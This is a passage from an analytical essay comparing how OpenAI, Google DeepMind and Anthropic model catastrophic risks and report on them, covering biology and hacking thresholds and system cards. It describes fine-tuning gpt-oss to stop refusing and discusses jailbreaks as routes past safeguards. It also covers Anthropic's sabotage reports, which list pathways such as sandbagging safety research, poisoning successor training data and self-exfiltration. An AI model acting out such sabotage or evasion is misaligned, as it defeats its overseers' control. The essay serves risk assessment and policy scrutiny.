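The difference between experts and students is also hard to interpret, because only the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. They may have gained more because of that or because they knew more biology. This gap in the evidence matters because OpenAI's current threshold is about novices.

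OpenAI also tried to work out how much uplift would matter, treating a score of eight out of ten as a sign of increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but this result was not statistically significant either. OpenAI called for research into how large an effect would be meaningful. The question was still open in 2026, when *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* proposed criteria for deciding when a model gives non-experts too much help.

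The study included no laboratory work, and OpenAI pointed out that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. Participants' search records also suggested that relevant information was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected. If so, finding information may not be where most people fail, and a model that makes the search easier may add little danger.

Later research has not settled the matter. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares OpenAI's result with an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. The review describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.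 OpenAI's current threshold specifies a novice with a basic technical background, which fits this suggestion.

By June 2025, OpenAI was giving more weight to practical skill. Fortune (2025) reported that its head of safety systems expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the high threshold for biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) singled out detailed step-by-step instructions and advice on fixing laboratory problems as risky in the wrong hands. It described access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining but not absolute barrier. OpenAI worried both about people with minimal expertise recreating known threats and about highly skilled people getting help with weapons.

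OpenAI said that experts on biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism had helped shape its threat model. It admitted that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways", but did not list them. OpenAI said it was holding back details that could help people get around its safeguards, but that reason does not cover its assumptions about where novices fail. Those may be an information hazard too, though OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

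OpenAI planned to test some of this directly by watching novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks. Meanwhile, it argued that waiting for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable. This is a reason to act early but does not explain why the threshold is set at help for novices rather than at some lower level of ability.

### Attackers who can change the model

OpenAI can monitor people who use its models through its own service and block their requests. It loses that control when it releases a model with open weights, because anyone can download the model and retrain it. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this attacker as someone who has technical expertise,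 access to good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who cannot build an equally capable model from scratch.

The researchers then acted as this attacker and trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of ability. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Their in-house biology tests covered troubleshooting experiments, finding errors in laboratory protocols, practical knowledge that people rarely write down, and planning an attack.

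The retrained gpt-oss beat o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the high threshold, by one point on one of the in-house biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols.

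OpenAI's biology threshold concerns novices, and a novice could not do the retraining that Wallace and colleagues did. They acknowledged this in a footnote and treated their result as an upper limit on the help a novice could get. But they also noted that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so one skilled group could retrain a model that others then misuse.

The authors expected most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of their operations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks generally leave out this kind of attacker. The authors would treat a low score on their hacking tests as strong evidence that a model lacked important skills, but they would not treat a high score as proof that it had reached the threshold.

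Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 and with other open-weight models available in 2025, and concluded that it would add little to the risk from those models. OpenAI's framework instead uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. If developers compare each new release only with the previous one, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release appearing to matter. The comparison with o3 guards against this to some extent, because OpenAI had judged o3 directly against the framework's threshold.

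The comparison with rival models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss added. The researchers retrained gpt-oss to find its worst case but did not retrain the rival models in the same way, so the results for those models reflect something closer to normal use.

### What developers published together in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies have jointly published some of the newest threat analysis. The Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risks links to Google DeepMind's paper and recommends a similar bottleneck analysis. According to the Forum, a threat model should set out the steps of an attack, the skills and resources required, the likely damage, and the stages where AI would make a significant difference. This list is close to the rationale checklist, except that the Forum does not ask companies to justify where they set each threshold.

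The Forum identified two reasons why this is hard. Developers have not agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift, so each company decides for itself. They also have not decided how to compare a small amount of help for many novices with a large amount for one capable attacker.

The Frontier Model Forum published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* on 31 July 2026. The brief covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and the specialised software that biologists use. The Forum drew on experts from its member companies and elsewhere to distinguish two dangers. Agents could lower the barriers to entry by choosing and running tools that a user does not understand, or raise the ceiling of harm by helping skilled people develop more advanced threats. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in 2024 between wider access and greater novelty.

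Besides novices and experts, the Forum considered agents that carry out parts of the work themselves, which might be harder to notice or interrupt. It reported early evidence that safeguards built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. The brief is preliminary and contains no probability estimates or proposed thresholds.

The companies' own recent statements on biology give much more attention to defence. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a five-part plan that includes earlier warning systems and giving trusted defenders access to its models. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described more than 15 partnerships aimed at preventing misuse and detecting outbreaks. Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, cited the company's own tests in saying that it had not reached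 its critical capability level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Anthropic now puts most of its threat analysis in its Risk Reports.

### Whether the papers bind the frameworks

A paper can explain a threshold without committing the company to anything. The four works by Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ in how closely they connect to company policy.

| Work | Connection to the framework | Role in company decisions |
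|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology study, January 2024 | Part of the company's work under its Preparedness Framework | One possible "tripwire" for further testing |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, March 2025 | Cites version 2.0 but names none of its thresholds | Helps the company target its safeguards |
| OpenAI, biology statement, June 2025 | Defines the high threshold in a footnote | States company policy on releasing models that reach it |
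| Wallace and colleagues, August 2025 | Quotes the definition of the high threshold | Contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss |

The open-weight paper most clearly affected a decision, and it also has the clearest disclaimer. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to reach a final judgment on the model's risk, because OpenAI also considers its threat models, safeguards and other evidence. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight OpenAI gave the paper's findings. Rodriguez and colleagues included no such disclaimer, but they did not connect their cost estimates to a threshold either.

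The connection is weaker in the other direction, from framework to paper. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, points readers to publications by the UK government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, but not to the company's own paper on cyberattacks. A similar footnote in version 3.0 also omits it. Google DeepMind still seems to use the paper's approach, since it asks in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* how far the model could reduce the cost of high-impact cyberattacks. But nothing in the version 3.1 footnote would stop the company from switching to another method without changing its framework.

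Papers also go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind has updated its framework twice since Rodriguez and colleagues cited version 2.0. OpenAI's 2024 study compared GPT-4 with the internet of the time, and fifteen months later the company issued a new framework with a different baseline. A reader who uses an old paper to interpret a current threshold has to check whether the attacker, the harm and the baseline are still the same.

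OpenAI's wording for its high threshold varied between two documents in summer 2025. In June, OpenAI described the threshold as meaningful assistance that enables novices to create biological or chemical threats. In August, Wallace and colleagues described it as meaningful "counterfactual" uplift that allows novices to create known biological threats. The August wording is narrower because it excludes help that novices could already get elsewhere, as well as new threats.

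## System cards and capability reports for single models

A developer writes its safety framework before it builds most of the models the framework will cover. Once a model is ready, the developer has to decide whether the model crosses each threshold, and it publishes the decision with some of the evidence in a report on that model. Anthropic and OpenAI call this report a system card. Google DeepMind summarises its findings in a model card and publishes the full results in a separate safety report.

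Developers can't test a model by letting it cause a catastrophe, so they give it tasks that each represent one step of a pathway to harm, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. They decide what score would worry them, then use the score to argue for a conclusion about the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, this testing aims to determine whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety. Developers use the threat model to estimate how much those abilities would increase the risks.

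Suppose, in the invented fraud example, that a developer tries a new voice-cloning model on 1,000 volunteers and 25 of them agree to send money. The success rate is 2.5%, below the 3% threshold, but a sample of this size has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The true rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 3.5%, so the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. If the developer tested 10,000 volunteers and got the same rate, the range would shrink to roughly 2.2% to 2.8%, and the developer could say the model was below the threshold.

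Adding more calls to a study would not show whether its volunteers react like a frightened grandparent at home. For biological weapons, doubt about whether a study reflects real life matters far more than sample size. Google DeepMind calls the gap between test results and real-world risk an open question, especially for work that depends on practical laboratory skill. It treats a low score on multiple-choice questions as an indirect sign that a model is less likely to help an attacker. A high score shows only that the model has knowledge an attacker would need, which isn't enough to cause harm. The tests therefore become less conclusive as models improve, and since 2025 all three companies have had to act on models without being able to confirm or rule out that they were dangerous.

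### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter protections its policy required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic applied these protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level of capability, and was still investigating.

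Anthropic's argument rests on comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier, was far enough below the threshold to need no extra protection, although it had improved on some proxy tasks for weapons work. Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model in the same generation, improved less and did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic shows how the three models rank but does not report how far Opus 4 was from the threshold. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports individual test results, including virology tasks, sessions with expert testers, and trials of how much the model helped people with acquiring a weapon.

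Anthropic declined to describe the steps of its threat models, "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". This is a broader reason for secrecy than the usual one, because publishing a pathway could encourage people to try even if it did not help them succeed. On bottlenecks, Anthropic said only that the work takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, fails easily, and often has one or more steps that hold people back. It based this on consultations with biosecurity experts at SecureBio, Deloitte and elsewhere.

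The experts also told Anthropic that most of the danger from an AI model comes from help with long processes, for which an attacker would have to return to the model many times. Anthropic's safeguards therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, which an attacker could use repeatedly, more than on single questions whose answers are easy to look up. Anthropic worries less about jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, because a badly impaired model would probably be of little use to an attacker. Readers can follow this argument from threat to safeguard without learning anything dangerous, which suggests that developers could publish more reasoning of this kind.

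In a footnote, Anthropic listed what it was still unsure about, including how long someone would need access to the model before it helped them, how many people might try (it gave no range), and whether the pathway was becoming more or less complex.

Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to weaker protections if further testing cleared it, but later models made this less relevant. In the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a capability level it calls CB-1.

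### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months after Anthropic. The agent is a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, use a computer terminal and work with a user's files. OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a thread on X quoted by Fortune that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a weapon and sending suspicious ones to experts for review.

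In its summary of the decision, OpenAI identified the actor and the harm but did not say which step the agent would help with. It probably had laboratory work in mind, as in its June statement on biology. According to *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, OpenAI named two routes to misuse, helping beginners and making experts more effective. The high threshold, as stated in the card, concerns only beginners.

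OpenAI's reason for changing its verdict at this point is less clear. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Zach Stein-Perlman of the blog ailabwatch reported that the agent performed similarly to past models such as o3 on OpenAI's evaluations, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the high threshold. One possible explanation is that the agent can carry out some of the work itself, and OpenAI did list terminal access and a wider group of users among the new risks. Another is that OpenAI had come to think o3 was already too close to the threshold. If OpenAI did not base the change on test scores, readers need to know its actual basis.

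A precautionary verdict makes sense when waiting for proof could lead to deaths and the safeguards are a comparatively small burden. But outsiders learn very little about the model from it, because a model that barely raises suspicion gets the same label as one that almost certainly exceeds the threshold. Weeks after the agent's release, OpenAI used nearly identical wording for GPT-5's reasoning version, so a reader comparing the two statements could not tell which model was more dangerous or whether OpenAI had learned anything in between.

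Stein-Perlman also complained that OpenAI did not say whether it had the security controls that its framework requires at the high level. He called the standard so vague that outsiders could not disprove a claim to meet it.

### Google DeepMind and Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published much more about its reasoning. It defines its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the attacker's resources ("low to medium resourced" actors), while Anthropic and OpenAI define theirs by the attacker's training. Google DeepMind built attack scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, then estimated the harm from each. It called these estimates highly uncertain and used them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise. Its report includes neither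 the scenarios nor the estimates.

In one test, experts worked through the scenarios stage by stage. At each stage, they tried to get something better out of the model than a short summary of what the internet alone would provide. This comes fairly close to testing a pathway, because it sets a baseline at every step. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the experts found that the model mostly saved time, and that its answers lacked correct multi-step instructions an attacker could act on. A separate team of outside testers studying chemical and biological risks found that the model saved time for people with technical training but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less.

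Google decided that saving time was not enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. For hacking, however, it measures risk by how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, and most of that cost is the time of skilled people. The difference may be justified, because a hacker who saves a month can launch another attack, while a novice who finds information faster may still fail in the laboratory. But this holds only if laboratory skill is the main obstacle, and Google did not name the stages at which its would-be attackers fail.

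Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices using only the internet on practical laboratory work. This measures practical help much more directly than a written test does, but Google published no figures from the trial and said only that it provided a useful signal.

Google describes its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro as a "holistic, expert-led decision" based on all the tests rather than any single score. It does use alert thresholds, which are results that prompt a closer look. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold for these weapons, and Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the full threshold as well. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not.

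Google then updated its framework. Gemini 3 Pro beat Deep Think on a set of biology research questions and did about as well on a virology test, but did not reach the new alert threshold. Google says the new approach is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That may well be true, but without figures for the old and new thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether the new one is better calibrated or just less sensitive.

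Some of Google's threat modelling appears in this report and not in its framework. For AI that automates AI research, the report describes four dangers:

- People with bad intentions could find it easier to develop dangerous AI.
- Developers could come to depend on systems that quietly undermine their work.
- Countries or companies could gain a destabilising lead.
- Progress could outrun the institutions that are supposed to oversee it.

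Google set the thresholds at levels that it judged, overall, to call for stronger safeguards. It did not try to estimate how a model would change these risks, because they are abstract and have no historical record.

### Hacking

Developers can test hacking more directly than biology because they can have a model attack a copy of a real computer system and see whether it gets in. In Google's main hacking test, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version but none of the 13 in the newer version from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the full threshold. The test draws on the framework by Rodriguez and colleagues.

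In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. It was the first model OpenAI launched at that level. In August, OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level, and on 1 September it confirmed this and described the attacks the model could carry out without human direction.

That description is more informative than saying that OpenAI could not rule something out, because it identifies the work the model takes over. Part of that work is finding unknown flaws, which Rodriguez and colleagues thought was too expensive for most groups. The description still leaves out who would use the ability and how much damage they would do. Those questions matter less if OpenAI restricts the model to trusted testers, but they are very important for deciding how long the restrictions should last.

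### Anthropic and novel weapons

Anthropic now says its strongest models have CB-1 abilities, so the open question in its system cards is whether they reach CB-2. That threshold concerns novel weapons and an AI that can stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic has concluded that each of its recent models falls short of it, though its reasons have varied.

| Model | Date of card, 2026 | Anthropic's verdict and reason |
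|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Not CB-2, but a much less clear judgement than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Not CB-2, by comparison with Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not CB-2, "with some uncertainty"; falls short of replacing rare experts |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not CB-2; only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of its disqualifying weaknesses |
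| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Not CB-2; strong at literature review and computation, weak in scientific judgement |

When each model is compared with the last one, uncertainty about the earlier model carries over. If Anthropic was unsure about Mythos 5.1, showing that Opus 5.5 is only slightly different leaves it about as unsure as before. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic added a better argument. It said that the new model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts. This argument does not depend on how small each step is. It stays valid until a model overcomes the weaknesses, and outsiders can check whether one has.

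Anthropic described some of these weaknesses in its card for Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model on research scenarios, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants on bacteriophages and 14 of 16 on rare earths said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

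Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the teams used all of it, the model made them about seven times faster. The estimated time saved grew by almost 80% in seven weeks, but no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model cited loosely relevant research, overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and misjudged which technical details mattered. The low feasibility scores are the more relevant evidence for CB-2, which is about replacing an expert, because a large part of an expert's work is knowing which ideas are worth pursuing. The rapid growth in time saved is still a reason to repeat the exercise often.

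Anthropic's safeguards also reveal something about its threat models. In 2025 it said that the classifiers on Opus 4, separate AI systems that monitor conversations, blocked only a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the general-use version of the model blocked most biology research tasks and passed those requests to an older model. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version.

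Blocking most research is a strong measure against a level of danger that Anthropic says its models have not reached. Anthropic probably does it because work on a novel weapon is hard to tell from ordinary biology, and because it has doubts about its own assessment. It was about as cautious after concluding "not reached, with some uncertainty" as it had been in 2025 after concluding "cannot rule out."

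### From test result to risk

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for how developers describe their tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues argued that many reports contain too little information for a third party to vouch for the quality of the tests. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist when they write a report, and readers can use it to assess one.

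A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports predate STREAM, so the comparison is a baseline, not a test of compliance. The paper notes that several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as government AI safety institutes, and argues that public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

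The first version of STREAM focuses on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 depends heavily on an exercise with human teams and graders, so some of the most important evidence in 2026 falls outside that focus.

thezvi's objection would remain even if the reporting were perfect. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but he argues that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then goes by its overall impression. He wants the company to say what result would have changed its mind, and he raises the same question about its hacking verdict. He doubts that the current method would catch a decisive improvement in advance, because every release looks like a modest step from the one before.

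Anthropic said in 2025 that dangerous abilities are inherently hard to test for, and that reaching a verdict takes longer as models approach a threshold. Google DeepMind says it adds a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models, and applies safeguards if it still cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. These are reasons for caution when the evidence is unclear, but not for keeping the pass mark private. Publishing the feasibility score that would have changed Anthropic's verdict, say 5 out of 10, would give an attacker no information about how to build a weapon.

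Anthropic also argues more broadly for flexibility, on the grounds that tests go out of date too quickly to write into a policy. This argument is also weaker for system cards, because the developer has already run the tests and made its decision by the time a card comes out. It could publish the result that would have changed its decision on this model without promising to use the same test or threshold for the next one.

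Anthropic's 2026 cards explain more than its activation report did. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview and the September card for Mythos 5.1 both sort the automated biology tests by whether they bear on CB-1 or CB-2, so readers can see which threat each test represents. The April card also includes trials that measure how much the model helps people with virology procedures and with a catastrophic scenario. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that card, notes that Anthropic now puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on its overall assessment of risk. The reasoning behind that assessment therefore matters more, because fewer decisions follow automatically from a score.

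In thezvi's view, OpenAI's reports have not improved in the same way. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card for that model stingy after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and wrote that it told him relatively little about what was going on. He was comparing the cards as a whole, not their treatment of weapons in particular.

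## Company-wide risk reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports now contain most of its threat analysis. They cover all its models, including some it uses only internally, whereas system cards cover one model at a time. The reports also assess how well Anthropic's safeguards reduce the risk from those models.

### The sabotage reports that came first

Anthropic's reporting began with a single threat. On 28 October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which examined the risk that the company's models would act autonomously in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and described the work as practice for duties that Anthropic's policy might later include. The assessment focused on early summer, so it was several months out of date when it appeared (Anthropic, 2025).

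*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses an analysis that took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and came to about 60 pages. The analysis described nine pathways to catastrophic harm. Developers usually argue that a model is too weak to cause harm, that it has no harmful goals, or that they would stop it. Bowman found these three categories inadequate for current models, which could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

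Anthropic published a second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. In a statement quoted by NDTV, the company explained that it had expected models after Opus 4.5 to come close to its threshold for autonomous AI research, and had promised a sabotage report for each new frontier model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* adds that the company did not want to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". It therefore wrote the report its policy would require above the threshold without first settling whether Opus 4.6 was above it.

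The argument combines four claims:

- Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- Tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
- The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from those tests.
- It has limited ability to reason without leaving a written trace or to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would struggle to do serious harm under monitoring.

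Anthropic does not consider any one of these claims sufficient. The evidence for the first includes a review of the environments in which it trained Opus 4.6. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, scored each environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage a model to seek power or wide influence. No environment scored above 18, though the scoring failed to run on a few. These scores are only as reliable as Opus 4.5's judgement, since Anthropic had no precise definition to check them against.

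### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models Anthropic has publicly released as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already reported. If a much more capable model arrives between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of it.

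In each report, Anthropic must describe and justify its threat models, present its evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, discuss how well its safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. It must also say whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold, explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks, and list significant changes to its safeguards since the last report.

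If Anthropic concludes that the absolute risk is high but wants to continue partly because its marginal risk is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors. If the small marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

These rules cover much of the rationale checklist but not the seventh question. Anthropic has to say whether it has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't have to explain why the threshold is where it is. The policy also lets the company decide how much detail to give about each threat.

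### How Anthropic chooses its threats

In an appendix to the February 2026 report, Anthropic lists its criteria for prioritizing threats. A threat should combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and AI should clearly add to the risk from other technologies. Anthropic also compares scenarios with history, giving less weight to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether the threat would be hard to detect early and whether work on it would help with other threats.

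The first criterion resembles a calculation of expected damage, which multiplies each harm's probability by its size and adds up the results. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally. The appendix shows which questions Anthropic asked but includes none of the estimates, so readers cannot compare a threat it chose with one it rejected.

Elsewhere in the February report, Anthropic explains that it left out radiological and nuclear weapons because access to materials holds attackers back more than lack of knowledge does, so AI would speed up their work less. The policy's threshold table doesn't give this reason. Among the remaining weapons, Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, because it expects that attackers would need many smaller chemical attacks to cause comparable harm, which would give the authorities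 more chances to catch them.

Hacking is not among the priority threats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report, thezvi accepts that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks Anthropic should deal with it anyway. The February report also briefly repeats Anthropic's earlier point about defenders.

### Sabotage and a 50% rise in the odds

The February report covers four threat models: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. Anthropic added a discussion of magnitude to the sabotage section, which otherwise repeats much of the earlier report on Opus 4.6.

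Anthropic explains the threat itself in some detail. A company or government might rely on AI models to write critical code, and the models could use that access to tamper with its systems or decisions. They might do so because they always pursue dangerous goals, because they sometimes do, or by mistake. Anthropic divides the threat into eight pathways:

- underperforming on safety research in general
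- undermining particular safety projects
- leaving weaknesses in code for later models to use
- tampering with later models' training data
- copying itself out of the company's control
- running unnoticed inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers
- interfering with government decisions

Anthropic explains the role of AI in one sentence, because the AI is itself the actor. The size of the harm is harder to estimate, since sabotage might do little direct damage while making a later disaster more likely. Anthropic focuses on cases where sabotage would raise the probability of a transformative global catastrophe by 50% or more, reasoning that a 50% rise makes the expected harm about half that of the catastrophe itself.

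In an invented example, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and would cause 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 2% × 1,000 = 20 units. If sabotage raises the chance to 3%, the expected harm rises by 10 units, or 50%, to 30.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the sabotage happens and succeeds. If the chance of that were one in ten, the expected addition would be 1 unit, not 10. The 50% figure also describes the cases Anthropic chose to prioritise, so it is not an estimate of what sabotage would do. In the main text, Anthropic calls the potential impact "nearly as big" as that of the catastrophes, which overstates a figure of 50%.

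Anthropic considers catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people closely review what they produce. It considers sabotage highly plausible if models do important work with very little supervision, as senior technical staff do. The likelihood then depends on the models' goals and on monitoring. Anthropic gives no probabilities, but outsiders can follow which of these conditions are changing. The company prioritizes sabotage because it considers this harm plausible once models can do the work of its research scientists, and because it wants early experience with problems it expects to get harder. It rated the current risk as very low but not negligible.

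According to the summary, automated research could shift power within or between countries, or lead to harm by AI systems with dangerous goals. Anthropic rated the risk as very low because its models could not yet automate the necessary work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support this conclusion.

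### Known chemical and biological weapons

The threat is an individual or small group with limited resources who wants to commit mass murder. Anthropic thinks a sufficiently capable model could raise a novice to the level of an expert. It describes the obstacles these attackers face only in broad terms, as a lack of knowledge, skill or automation. It also reports that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that turns theory into results.

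The magnitude of the harm has the most evidence behind it. Anthropic cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and cost the United States about $16 trillion, and that the 1918 flu killed 2% of the world's population. These figures come from past pandemics, so they show how bad the worst outcome could be but not how often an amateur's attempt would lead to it. Anthropic treats the share of the damage attributable to AI as a separate question that depends on the case.

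Likelihood is the weakest part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic notes that chemical and biological attacks have been rare and have caused limited casualties. Preliminary analysis suggests that AI could make them materially more likely, but the methods are very uncertain, and Anthropic doesn't estimate the likelihood with or without AI. It argues that even a modest increase deserves high priority because defences are hard to build and there might be no warning. This argument is a reason to take the threat seriously, but it could be used to justify almost any threshold.

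The report does include a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The baseline group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times the baseline, or 70%. The 63% score has a margin of plus or minus 13 points, so its range includes 70%. Every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic doesn't explain the 2.8 figure where it presents the result.

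Much of the rest concerns how someone could get the model's help despite the safeguards. Anthropic keeps its 2025 assumption that attackers need help over a long period, which it puts at dozens of answers over weeks or months. It says it cannot be confident of this, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and need no more help. In that case the safeguards would still reduce the risk, but Anthropic would be less sure by how much.

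Anthropic lists eight ways an attacker might get lasting help from its model, from using a publicly known jailbreak to stealing the model, and redacts one of them. The seven it describes are all ways of getting past its own protections. The list does not cover the steps between receiving the model's help and causing harm, which would be the most dangerous part of the pathway to publish.

Anthropic quantified one of these assumptions in 2025, when it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten (36 to 73 days a year). By February 2026, it knew of no such jailbreak in at least the previous six months, although fixing those its testers found privately had taken longer than it hoped. It said it would treat a period when its filters failed as similar to, but worse than, a period with a working jailbreak, and that it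 expected such failures to be rare.

### Novel weapons

Anthropic says less about novel weapons because it knows less about them. It mainly considers moderately well-resourced weapons programmes, and cites a US government report as credible evidence that secret programmes exist. It compares the AI to a team of world-class experts who help with ideas, design and improvements. On the scale of harm, it refers back to its section on known weapons and argues that weapons designed to be worse than any natural pandemic could do even more damage.

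The argument about likelihood has a clearer structure than the one for known weapons. Someone would have to try to develop such a weapon in breach of international agreements, succeed, and then release it, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

"Plausible" could mean a wide range of probabilities, though. If each of the three steps had a 10% chance given the one before, the whole sequence would have a one in a thousand chance. At 50% each, it would have a one in eight chance. Anthropic does not discuss how much AI would change the chance of success at each step. Doubling the chance of success at the second step would double the chance of the whole sequence, even if AI had no effect on the other two.

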